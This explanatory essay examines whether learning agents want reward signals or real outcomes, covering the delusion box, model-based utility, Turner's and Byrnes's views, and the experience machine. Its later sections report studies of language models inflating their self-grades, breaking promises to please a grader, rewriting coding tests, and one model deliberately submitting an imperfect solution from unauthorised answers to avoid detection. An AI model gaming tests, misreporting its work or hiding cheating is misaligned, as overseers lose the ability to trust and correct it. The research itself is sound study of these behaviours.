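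Some of Soares's readers preferred to explain the charitable donation as signalling. People give more when others are watching, so perhaps they give to show that they have money to spare. Signalling probably explains part of charity, but it doesn't support the triggering argument. A donor who wants to impress his neighbours wants them to think well of him, and their thoughts are outside his head.

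If Soares's friend had wanted only a pleasant feeling about strangers' privacy, he could have got it more easily by never reading about surveillance.

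## Formal agents that can falsify their own inputs

Soares's robot takes the stamp because he programmed it to rank actions by predicted stamps. Between 2011 and 2016, several researchers studied this choice more generally. They formalized different goals, gave agents the power to alter their own observations, and worked out which agents would use it. Their results show which goals make the fourth step of the triggering argument true, so that faking the signal serves the agent as well as the real thing.

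### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, 2011) describes a device called the delusion box. The box applies a function *d* to each observation *o* before it reaches the agent, so the agent sees *d*(*o*). At first *d* changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it at every step, for example to show a blue sky whatever the weather.

Ring and Orseau's agents are four versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program could produce, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Ring and Orseau gave each version a different goal and assumed that it had explored enough to be fairly sure the box existed.

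The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation and tries to collect as much as it can. With the box, it can set its reward to 1 every time. Suppose it assigns probability *p* to the box existing, and expects an average reward of *r* if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone gives at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

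The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. The agent judges whether it has succeeded by its observations. If real success takes five steps, but the box can display a convincing sequence in two, the agent will use the box as soon as it thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that the box exists.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something monotonous, so the complicated world outside no longer causes it any errors.

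The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that mostly leaves the box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as possible, and made-up observations don't help it learn what lies behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in their environment, "but only in some inner value".

They offered these results as arguments, not full proofs, but the reasoning is convincing. The first three agents use the box because their formulas reward them for seeing certain things, which the box can show them. The knowledge-seeker's score also depends only on its observations, but it can't get a high score by inventing them. So even an agent scored entirely on its observations may have no use for false ones.

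Ring and Orseau also asked what would happen if the world could rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeker with the box gets perfect reward as long as its program stays intact, so only a change to that program can threaten its reward. In a simplified case, they argued that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Unlike the woman with the thalamic electrode, who became almost completely inactive, this agent would watch carefully for threats. It can do so because it needs to falsify only its reward, not the rest of what it observes. The prediction-seeker has a harder time because it must look at the world to avoid danger, and looking leads to prediction errors.

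### Calling a coin behind a window

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) thought the problem came from defining an agent's goals by its observations. He noticed that he didn't judge his own goals that way. For example, he couldn't see his dogs, but he considered them reasonably happy because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. When he watched a film, his observations were in a sense false, but he used them to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

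He therefore proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model.

One of his two examples is equivalent to guessing which face a coin behind a window will show. The coin is tossed again at every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent gets 1 if its latest guess matches the coin at the next step and 0 if it doesn't. It can also paint either face of the coin on the window. If it keeps the window clear, it is certain to be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, which averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It keeps the window clear because, if it kept the window painted, it would lose track of the coin and average 0.5.

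If the agent's goal were for its calls to match what it *sees*, it would paint the window to match each call and score 1 every time. The agent that cares about the coin doesn't paint the window, even though doing so would make every call match what it sees.

The agent also has to learn that the coin and the view are different things. Hibbard gives it a training period in which it can paint the window for a step or two and then stop. When it stops, it usually sees the same face as before. Something must have stored that face while the agent couldn't see it, so its model needs separate variables for the coin and the view. This partly answers muflax's puzzle about how a brain full of signals could represent anything else. It also suggests how Ruth could represent the cause of a taste separately from the taste, since a model with hidden causes can predict experience better than one without.

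The agent avoids falsifying its observations only because it needs the information. Hibbard points out that in a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model wouldn't need to observe anything, so it would have no reason to avoid false observations. That seems harmless, because an agent that already knows how a coin will land won't be fooled by a false observation of it.

Hibbard also proved that an agent won't rewrite its own utility function, assuming that it discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its present standards, and that nothing outside can read or alter its program. The proof applies to every utility function, including the reward-seeker's, but the reward-seeker has no need to change its goal because the box already fully satisfies that goal.

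### A lost game of chess

Hibbard had given two examples of agents that don't delude themselves, but acknowledged that these didn't prove the result for any broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter proved a simple general version in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They divide the state of the world, *s*, into the distortion *d*, which is whatever the agent has done to its reward sensor, and the inner state, which is everything else, including the chessboard. A judge scores the board, with *u'*(*s*) equal to 1 if the agent has won and −1 if it has lost. The agent's sensor reports *d*(*u'*(*s*)).

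Consider two agents that have just lost a game. The reward agent's utility is the reward after any distortion, *u*(*s*) = *d*(*u'*(*s*)). The board agent's utility depends only on the inner state, so it is 1 for a won position and −1 for a lost one.

| After the lost game | Reward agent's utility | Board agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor left alone | −1 | −1 |
| Sensor clamped to 1 | 1 | −1 |

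The reward agent gains 2 by clamping its sensor, and the board agent gains nothing. The theorem is that if utility depends only on the inner state, an action's value is the sum of each inner state's utility multiplied by its probability given that action, so the distortion does not enter the calculation.

Once the game is over, the board agent has no reason to tamper with its sensor and no reason to refuse, because it doesn't care whether the sensor works. It does have a reason to refuse if tampering means leaving a game in progress and cuts its chance of winning from 60% to 10%. Playing on is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the board agent, and tampering is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it plays on. The reward agent leaves the game, because tampering guarantees it a reward of 1.

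Both agents have goals about the state of the world, because a sensor's setting is as much a fact about the world as a rook's position. So defining a goal on a world model doesn't by itself prevent wireheading.

The theorem assumes that the state divides cleanly into an inner state and a distortion, that utility depends only on the inner state, and that the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs. Everitt and Hutter also consider only a single choice. The result follows almost entirely from the assumption about utility, and the proof is a few lines long.

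They also prove an approximate version. If distortion can change the utility of a state by at most 0.05, the agent can gain at most 0.05 by tampering. Since a win is worth 2 more than a loss, the agent would give up at most 2.5 percentage points of its chance of winning to tamper.

Their main theorem is about an agent that doesn't know its true goal and treats rewards as evidence of it. This agent can cheat by changing the evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it should avoid losing and a one-third chance that it should try to lose. It can either lose or reach a neutral position, which is worth 0 under both goals. If it loses and clamps its sensor to 1, it will take the reward as proof that losing was the goal, and by that standard it scores 1.

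Everitt and Hutter prevent this by letting the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects afterward match those predicted by its current beliefs about its goal. In their analogy, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't convince you that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Under this rule, losing is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

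The theorem also requires that the agent's predictions about rewards agree with its beliefs about its goal whenever the sensor is working, and that at least one available action passes the test. Everitt and Hutter further assume that the sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately tampers with it. They call the result a tentative starting point and leave open how to extend it to a series of choices.

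### A wrong model, or the wrong part of a good one

An agent that values states of its model may still do disastrous things if the model is wrong. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, a chess agent might cover its own camera because it mistook the lens cap for a captured pawn. It would still want to win but would be mistaken about how to do so.

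The agent could also have an accurate model and value the wrong part of it. Its designers have to describe its goal before it has learned its model, with a specification such as "John Smith is healthy". The agent then looks for something in the model that fits the specification. Hibbard admits that it may find nothing, or several things. Suppose the designers of a chess agent specify winning with photographs of won positions. The part of the model that fits best could be the image from the camera. The agent would then hold a photograph of a won position in front of the lens, even if its model correctly represented the game as lost.

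Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good specifications. Everitt and Hutter are less confident, especially about vague goals such as making people happy and about neural networks whose internal states designers can't interpret. Their caution seems justified, but if an agent wants camera images because someone described its goal badly, that is no reason to think that all agents want such things.

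A deeper objection applies even when the specification fits the right thing. Hibbard acknowledges that the utility function refers to a variable in the agent's model, not the one in the environment. A defender of the triggering argument could therefore say that the agent wants its coin variable to match its call, and that changing the variable directly would satisfy that want just as well.

But the agent would refuse to change the variable, for the same reason the paperclip maximiser doesn't rewrite its estimate. Its present model predicts that after the change it would lose track of the coin and make worse calls. Hibbard's mathematics doesn't cover this case, because it treats the agent's physical machinery as outside the environment.

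The agent's refusal shows that it doesn't value the variable for its own sake, but doesn't explain why the variable stands for the coin. The same question arose about Ruth's cherries, and the proofs assume an answer to it. They show that an agent can have goals about the world if it can represent the world, but they can't show that any agent does represent it.

### Agents that are part of their world

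Later work questioned the assumption that an agent stands outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game who can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. A real agent is part of its environment and made of the same material as everything else in it. Because it is smaller than the world, it can't store an accurate model of every detail, and the true description of the world isn't among the hypotheses it considers.

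This matters for Hibbard's solution, because his agents avoid false observations by relying on a good model. If an agent's model is always partly wrong, it will sometimes have to replace the model, and its goal may refer to something that the new model doesn't contain. *Embedded Agency* lists this among the major open problems and calls it an ontological crisis. (An ontology here is the set of things a model treats as existing.)

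de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had described the problem in the same year that Ring and Orseau described the delusion box. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms at all, and it will no longer be obvious which states satisfy its goal.

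He proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and giving it the value that the old goal gives them. To find a good translation, he requires that each model can stand in for the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate that result back, you should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar observations.

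De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program searched for a translation ten times. The best one matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the middle square of the new corridor about equally between the two middle squares of the old one. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

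Other goals would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand one square from the right-hand end, this translation would give the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, a partial success that nobody chose. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

He also notes that an agent with goals about its inputs avoids the problem, because its possible inputs stay the same however much its theories change. AIXI, for example, can always identify a high reward. The trade-off is that an agent can meet such goals by faking its inputs. Goals about the world are harder to meet that way, but they may stop making sense as the agent's theories change.

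People seem to manage the second kind fairly well. When scientists gave up the theory that heat was a fluid, people went on wanting warm houses. They also went on wanting their ice houses to stay cold in summer, when nobody was inside to feel it, which is hard to explain if they had only ever wanted to feel warm, as a defender of the triggering argument might say.

### Ghosts, trees and people you will never meet

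In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about hidden variables, which we infer rather than sense directly. Our eyes detect light, but we care about trees, cars and other people's happiness. We also care about how these things really are, not just our estimates of them. You might want someone who disappeared ten years ago to have a happy life, even though you will never find out whether they do.

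He illustrates the difference with an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. If the pictures don't show it, people will rate that world as highly as one without a genocide. If they rate a world lower only when they see news photographs of mass graves, the AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

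Wentworth also explains how an agent could value things it never thinks about. To choose between two actions, it only has to work out how their effects differ, so it can ignore everything that both leave unchanged. Its utility can therefore depend on the happiness of a stranger whose existence it never considers. Like the trust for great-great-grandchildren, this is a problem for the triggering argument. But Wentworth points out that the agent's choices can't show how much it values people they don't affect, so a defender of that argument can ask what evidence there is, beyond what people say, that real people have such values.

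Hidden variables are part of our models, and some of them may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what it would mean for them to be happy. Wentworth even says that talking about whether our values are "actually being satisfied" is a type error, meaning that values aren't the kind of thing that can be satisfied.

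That seems too strong, and Wentworth qualifies it. "Tree" picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree tells you something about others. An alien with a very different model of the world could discover the same pattern. So some hidden variables seem to correspond to things in the world, but Wentworth says we have no good general account of which ones do, or of what the correspondence is.

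People can value things that don't exist. A man who spends his savings looking for El Dorado wants to find the city, even though there is no such city. He must want more than to believe in it, because he already believed in it before he left home. So a defender of the triggering argument can't conclude that someone who values the happiness of ghosts must really value her own belief that they are happy, just because there are no ghosts.

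## A learner trained by reward and offered a drug it has never tried

Researchers wrote fixed goals for the agents that faced the delusion box, but nobody writes down an animal's goals, and most trained programs also get theirs from training. muflax thought that any mind built on reinforcement should wirehead if it could. Steve Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, agrees that reward shapes what people want, but he doesn't think this makes reward what they want. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains how what people want can differ from the reward that shaped it.

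### A planner and a demon

In Byrnes's account, the brain does the following:

1. It builds a world model from experience. For example, it learns that a dropped ball will bounce.
2. It learns a value function from the reward signals that followed different situations in the past. It can't look up the signal for something that hasn't happened yet, so you find out whether you enjoy a film the second time only by watching it again.
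3. When a plan comes to mind, it predicts the results with the world model, judges them by its present values, and acts on the plan that comes out best.

Byrnes pictures this as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them, where the demon stands for learning from prediction errors. The agent does all the planning. The demon understands nothing about the world and only compares how desirable something seemed with the reward signal that followed. If the two differ, the demon adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

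This simple version can't explain why the rats suddenly sought out a salty taste, because their stored value for it was negative. Byrnes therefore adds a layer in which the brain learns to predict what a plan will lead to, such as eating salt, and older parts of the brain determine how much that is worth given the body's current state.

### Before and after the first dose

Suppose taking a drug would give a woman a total reward signal of 10, counting all its consequences. She has never tried it and associates it with a neighbour whose life fell apart, so her brain assigns taking it a value of −5. It assigns going to work a value of 2, which is the reward work actually brings, so she goes to work.

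Then someone forces her to take a dose. The prediction error is 10 − (−5) = 15. If her learning rate is 0.5, the value of taking the drug rises by 7.5.

| Plan | Reward signal it brings | Value before the dose | Value after the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Go to work | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The next day she chooses the drug. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take six doses to change her choice. The drug would have given her the same reward signal on either day, so if she had ranked her plans by the signals they would bring, she would have taken it on the first day. In the electrode experiments, the rats likewise sought the current only after they had felt it.

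A defender of the triggering argument could say that the woman wanted reward signals all along and just made a bad forecast. If so, telling her that the drug would bring 10 should be enough to make her want it. Byrnes thinks this often isn't enough, and points out that people get addicted to cocaine by using it rather than by reading about it. He has never taken cocaine, and imagining taking it leaves him mostly unmoved, although he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings.

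This is only one man's introspection, and fear of addiction might explain it, as it might explain why Hibbard avoids methamphetamine. But if only fear held Byrnes back, he would probably feel some temptation too. His indifference suggests that knowing about a reward signal doesn't by itself make someone want it.

Byrnes uses "desire" very broadly, for anything that makes an agent do one thing when it could have done another. If someone says she exercised without wanting to, he would reply that she must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it appealing on balance. He admits that this is almost a tautology. It would also mean that Radioman wants his radios on, which many philosophers would reject. The drug example requires only that an agent's present values determine which plan it chooses, and that these values can differ from the reward signals the plans would bring, so it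 doesn't depend on this definition.

### Weak and strong drives to wirehead

An agent like this could still come to want its reward signals. If it happened to be thinking about them when an unexpected reward arrived, the demon would make that thought more attractive. Byrnes gives several reasons why this may not happen much.

One is timing. If credit goes mainly to whatever came just before the prediction error, the reward signal comes too late to get much of it.

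Another is a rule he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward signal. When she is older, she learns that activity in certain neurons also predicts it. But because the thought of sweets already predicts the signal, the thought of those neurons doesn't become more attractive. This is blocking, the effect seen in Schultz's monkeys.

Byrnes also suspects that the brain is biased towards crediting simple sensory features over abstract ideas, though he says he is still confused about how this works.

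Byrnes distinguishes two drives to wirehead that an agent might develop. An agent with a *weak* drive wants a higher reward signal, other things being equal, while an agent with a *strong* drive cares about nothing else. If we roughly equate these drives with wanting to feel good, almost everyone has the weak one and almost nobody has the strong one. Byrnes expects this because credit for rewards also goes to food, friendship and much else. A strong drive would develop only if the reward signal alone got the credit throughout the agent's life.

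The third step of the triggering argument is that we want everything else only as a means, which requires the strong drive. Evidence that people would like a higher reward signal supports only the weak drive.

A weak drive can still lead someone to wirehead, because "weak" here means only that the person also cares about other things. The drive may be powerful. Suppose a woman values each extra unit of reward signal at 1 and everything she would have to give up for an electrode at 50. She will turn down an electrode that offers 40 units and accept one that offers 60. Even if she accepts, she did care about what she gave up.

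### Values that would lose out

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not aim to maximise reward. He was mainly discussing programs that learn without a separate world model, by strengthening whatever tendencies led to a high reward signal. He argued that the computations strengthened this way are usually about something other than the signal. Many researchers had assumed that a clever enough program of this kind would try to get as much of the signal as possible.

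Suppose a robot's trainers press a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and each press sends it a reward signal. The signal strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself, but that doing so would strengthen its tendency to press the button until it did that instead of collecting rubbish. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it leaves the button alone.

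On this view, learned values resist wireheading because wireheading would displace them. Hibbard proved something similar for agents with a fixed utility function. Turner's robot has no such guarantee, because its values change whenever it gets a reward signal, even by accident. To resist, the robot also has to understand what the button would do to it, and Turner advises keeping the button away from it until it does.

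People don't protect all their values equally. Byrnes wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Some people suggest that the brain circuits behind our values act to preserve themselves, because the brain prunes circuits it doesn't use. That is speculative, and we don't need it to explain why wireheading puts people off. A plan that would leave you indifferent to your children looks terrible because you love them now.

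Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a high reward signal needn't produce agents that want one. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that care about that above all else. Besides, if the robot gets a signal only when rubbish reaches the bin, training selects just as strongly for getting rubbish into the bin. This is a good reply to the claim that trained agents must want reward signals, but it doesn't show that they won't, because a robot that wanted the signal and a robot that wanted tidy floors would do equally well in training.

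### When a learner already knows about reward

Turner's argument partly depends on the order in which a learner acquires its ideas. Children care about their friends and their dinner long before they hear about dopamine, so early rewards can't strengthen thoughts about reward signals. A language model, however, learns to predict text, including a great deal about reward, before anyone trains it with a reward signal. Turner has since acknowledged that he didn't take this into account in 2022. He now thinks it more likely that a trained system will pursue its reward signal, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't make this its main goal.

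Training on varied tasks may also favour an interest in reward. If a program is rewarded for both solving mazes and writing sonnets, what it learns about mazes helps only with mazes, but thinking about how to get a high reward signal may help with every task. Turner himself mentioned this possibility.

Some critics argue that people do pursue reward signals but are bad at it, and that a more intelligent agent would be better at it. The drug example seems to support them, since the woman refuses the drug only because her value for it is so far from 10. If all her values matched the signals her plans would bring, she would choose exactly as if she wanted only those signals. Byrnes partly agrees. He describes the agent and the demon together as a system that maximises reward, even though the agent that makes the plans wants other things.

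But intelligence alone wouldn't make her values match the rewards she would get. In Byrnes's account, the demon corrects a value only when a reward signal arrives, so the woman could become an expert on the drug, work out what signal it would produce, and still value it at −5.

In an online discussion, a critic challenged Byrnes on this point using the example of an agent that learns to want a button pressed. The critic suggested that a slightly smarter agent would notice the wire behind the button and the circuit it leads to, and come to care about those instead. Byrnes replied that an agent can know all about the wire and still want the button pressed. To this agent, short-circuiting the wire would ruin the thing it wanted and also stop it from caring about the button.

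Byrnes and the critic agreed that people who have never taken cocaine may not want it. The critic concluded that our own learning from reward can't fully explain what we want, and that evolution must have made us care about the real world. Byrnes concluded that learning from reward doesn't make such people want cocaine. Both views predict that people will turn down cocaine, so the fact that they do can't settle the disagreement.

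Byrnes doesn't claim his account rules out wireheading. He thinks controlling a robot with a remote-control reward button would be a bad idea, because the robot "might or might not" want to grab the remote. That seems right, and it means we have to test a particular learner to find out what it wants.

### Language models that mark their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested what happens when the marks a model gives itself determine its reward signal. Two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

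In the control version, the reward signal was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" version, the model also gave its answer a mark between 0 and 1, but the mark didn't affect the reward signal. In the "selfgrade" version, the reward signal was the model's own mark.

Models in the selfgrade version soon learned to give themselves nearly full marks. When Llama summarised articles, its reward signal rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with external scores.

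Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average mark minus the average accuracy. In the selfgrade version, it reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Inflation for summaries was about 0.55 even in the honest version, where the model gained nothing from a high mark. So more than half of the inflation for summaries was ordinary overconfidence, and letting the marks set the reward signal added only about 0.37. The other two tasks showed little or no inflation in the honest version.

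They also proved that a model in this position gets the highest signal by giving itself full marks, much as Ring and Orseau had argued for the delusion box. The proof doesn't establish what goal a model that behaves this way has.

This counts as wireheading. But a high signal followed every high mark, so a model could have learned to write high marks as a rat learns to turn left at a junction, without any idea of reward. These models were like the woman after she had been forced to take the drug. The experiment can't show whether a model that had never inflated its marks would choose to start.

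Llama's poor accuracy also doesn't show that it cared more about marks than about summaries, because nothing in the selfgrade version rewarded good summaries. Mistral inflated its marks in arithmetic too, but got about 75 per cent of the answers right. Africa and Ting note that larger models might behave differently, either by not cheating or by cheating more subtly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

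*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that resembles the devaluation experiments on rats, but the researchers changed what language models believed instead of what the models valued. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that cares about the developers' wishes will then behave the same way as one that cares about the grader's score.

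The researchers therefore gave the grader and the developers opposite preferences. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of a model to predict the text. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, their beliefs about the grader are affecting how they write code.

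The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how any model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the instructions because a model might not believe them or might realise it was being tested.

They applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points while it was being trained to solve problems and before any safety training. The later snapshots generally sided with the grader more, whether the documents set it against the leadership, users or European law. When the documents set two of these others against each other, the results changed much less over training. So the shift toward the grader wasn't just a result of later snapshots being more easily swayed by what they read.

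In another test, of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
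|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the late snapshot's belief about the grader made a difference of 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early one. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot had broken its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. A document about graders wouldn't remove a habit of breaking promises, so this result is much better evidence that a model is pursuing something than the inflated marks were.

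Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to pass coding tests by rewriting them. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b model and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to rewrite them.

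Both models had learned from a reward signal on similar tasks, but one came to care far more about the grader's preferences than the other. The two o3 snapshots also differed widely, although they came from the same training run. These differences are a problem for the triggering argument because they would be hard to explain if training by reward always made the reward signal the only thing a learner wanted.

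The evidence is limited because the o3 results come from a single training run and most of the tasks were short. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers checked their method on three models trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each model was trying to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which is plausible but also favours their method.

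### Approval, scores and the signal itself

Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other models. Anthropic, another AI company, reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only maximised its score on that task would have submitted a perfect solution. This model was plainly not just doing the task as asked, and perhaps it was trying to get a good score without being caught.

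The reasons a model gives may not be what drives its behavior, so it helps to examine its internal representations. Anthropic found that another of its models, Claude Fable 5, had an internal representation of its grader. When researchers counteracted this representation during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This shows that the representation affects the model's behavior, but a representation can help an agent get something without representing what the agent wants.

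A model that cares about its grader's verdict needn't care about its reward signal. The verdict comes from a process outside the model, and the signal is the number used to adjust the model afterwards. A model that wants a favourable verdict is a little like the donor who gives to charity to impress his neighbours, since both want approval from outside themselves. The promise test can't distinguish wanting the verdict from wanting a higher number, because the model could get a higher number only through the grader's verdict.

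One could separate them by offering the model the number without the verdict, as Soares's philosophers offered the robot a higher count without any stamps. Turner has proposed a similar test of whether a trained model reliably chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task when it can't have both. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model on increasingly serious ways to cheat and then gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. It did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is some evidence that cheating and wanting the signal are different, but the model was much less capable than today's.

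Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measure doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake. It might want approval only to avoid being retrained, so that it can keep some other goal. An employee who loves praise and one who fears losing his job may both flatter the boss. After the boss announces that she is leaving, only the one who loves praise still has a reason to flatter her.

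## The experience machine and what people say they would choose

Researchers had to change a language model's beliefs and see what it did to find out what it was pursuing, but philosophers have mostly asked people what they would choose. Since the 1970s, they have described an imaginary machine that gives its user any experience she likes, and most people say they wouldn't spend their lives in it. Many philosophers have taken this to show that people want more than experiences. An argument published in 1726 supports much the same conclusion without using the machine.

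### Butler on food and stones

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, attacked hedonism about motivation, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain. In his *Fifteen Sermons*, he asked why anyone enjoys eating food more than swallowing a stone. He answered that people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on an earlier desire for food. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher writing in 1930, thought that Butler had refuted the theory.

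The weak point in Butler's argument is the assumption that desire comes before pleasure. Marge enjoyed frog legs before she had any wish to eat them, and a baby presumably enjoys its first taste of sugar without having wanted it. Perhaps all desires begin this way, and Butler had the order backwards. Something happens to please us, and from then on we want it only because it has pleased us before.

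This reply works well for frog legs but less well for Ruth and her sick friend. His test results delight her, while the same results for a stranger would hardly affect her, and the difference is hard to explain unless she already wanted him to be well. A pleasure can also cause a desire without being what the desire is for. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys, and that some end up wanting it for itself.

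In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found a different fault in Butler's argument. Suppose pleasure always does depend on a desire for something else. Ruth wants food, she eats, and she feels pleasure. Hedonists can accept this and still say that she wanted the food because she wanted pleasure. Butler's argument doesn't refute them, because it concerns what happens after she wants the food and hedonism is a claim about why she wants it.

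Sober and Wilson are right that the argument doesn't refute hedonism, but hedonists still have to explain why her friend's recovery would please Ruth if she wants it only for the pleasure. They can explain the pleasure of food by its taste. With the friend, they have to say that her brain is simply disposed to be pleased by news that he is well. On Schroeder's theory, a similar disposition, to learn from such news rather than to be pleased by it, is already a desire for his recovery.

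### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. He asked whether you should plug in for life, having chosen your experiences in advance. You wouldn't know you were in the tank. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside.

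Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in. One of his explanations, quoted by the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, is that we want the experience of doing things only because we first want to do them, which is close to Butler's argument.

If we assume that the experience machine would set off more reward signals than an ordinary life does, it tests the triggering argument as well as hedonism. The argument's fourth step implies that plugging in would serve you at least as well as staying out. If you understand the offer and still refuse, you apparently want something that the signals don't give you.

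Philosophers infer from the refusals that people care about reality, and they usually go on to infer from this that contact with reality is good for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the second inference as an inference to the best explanation. It could fail even if the first succeeds, because people want many things that aren't good for them, such as another cigarette. Only the first inference matters for the triggering argument.

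Some people refused the machine because they had "responsibilities to others", and one philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such people were breaking the rules of the thought experiment, since the question was about their own good and Nozick had said that nobody would need them. That objection is reasonable in a study of well-being, but these refusals are especially useful evidence on whether people care about more than their own states.

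Other refusals serve neither purpose. In Nozick's original version, users come out of the tank every two years to choose their next experiences. In one survey, 9 per cent of the refusers said, roughly, that this would be depressing. About a third of the refusers seemed to ignore part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

### Learning that you are already in the machine

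In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a survey that asked people whether they would leave an experience machine, rather than whether they would enter one. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the scenario, a man comes to your door, says that your brain has been plugged into the machine by mistake, and offers to unplug you. De Brigard gave each group of about 24 undergraduates different information about the life they would go back to.

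| What students learned about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| It is nothing like your life so far | 41% |
| You are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people don't much mind whether their lives are real and mainly want to keep the ones they have. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. They could swap one for the other at no cost, but only about 10 per cent did.

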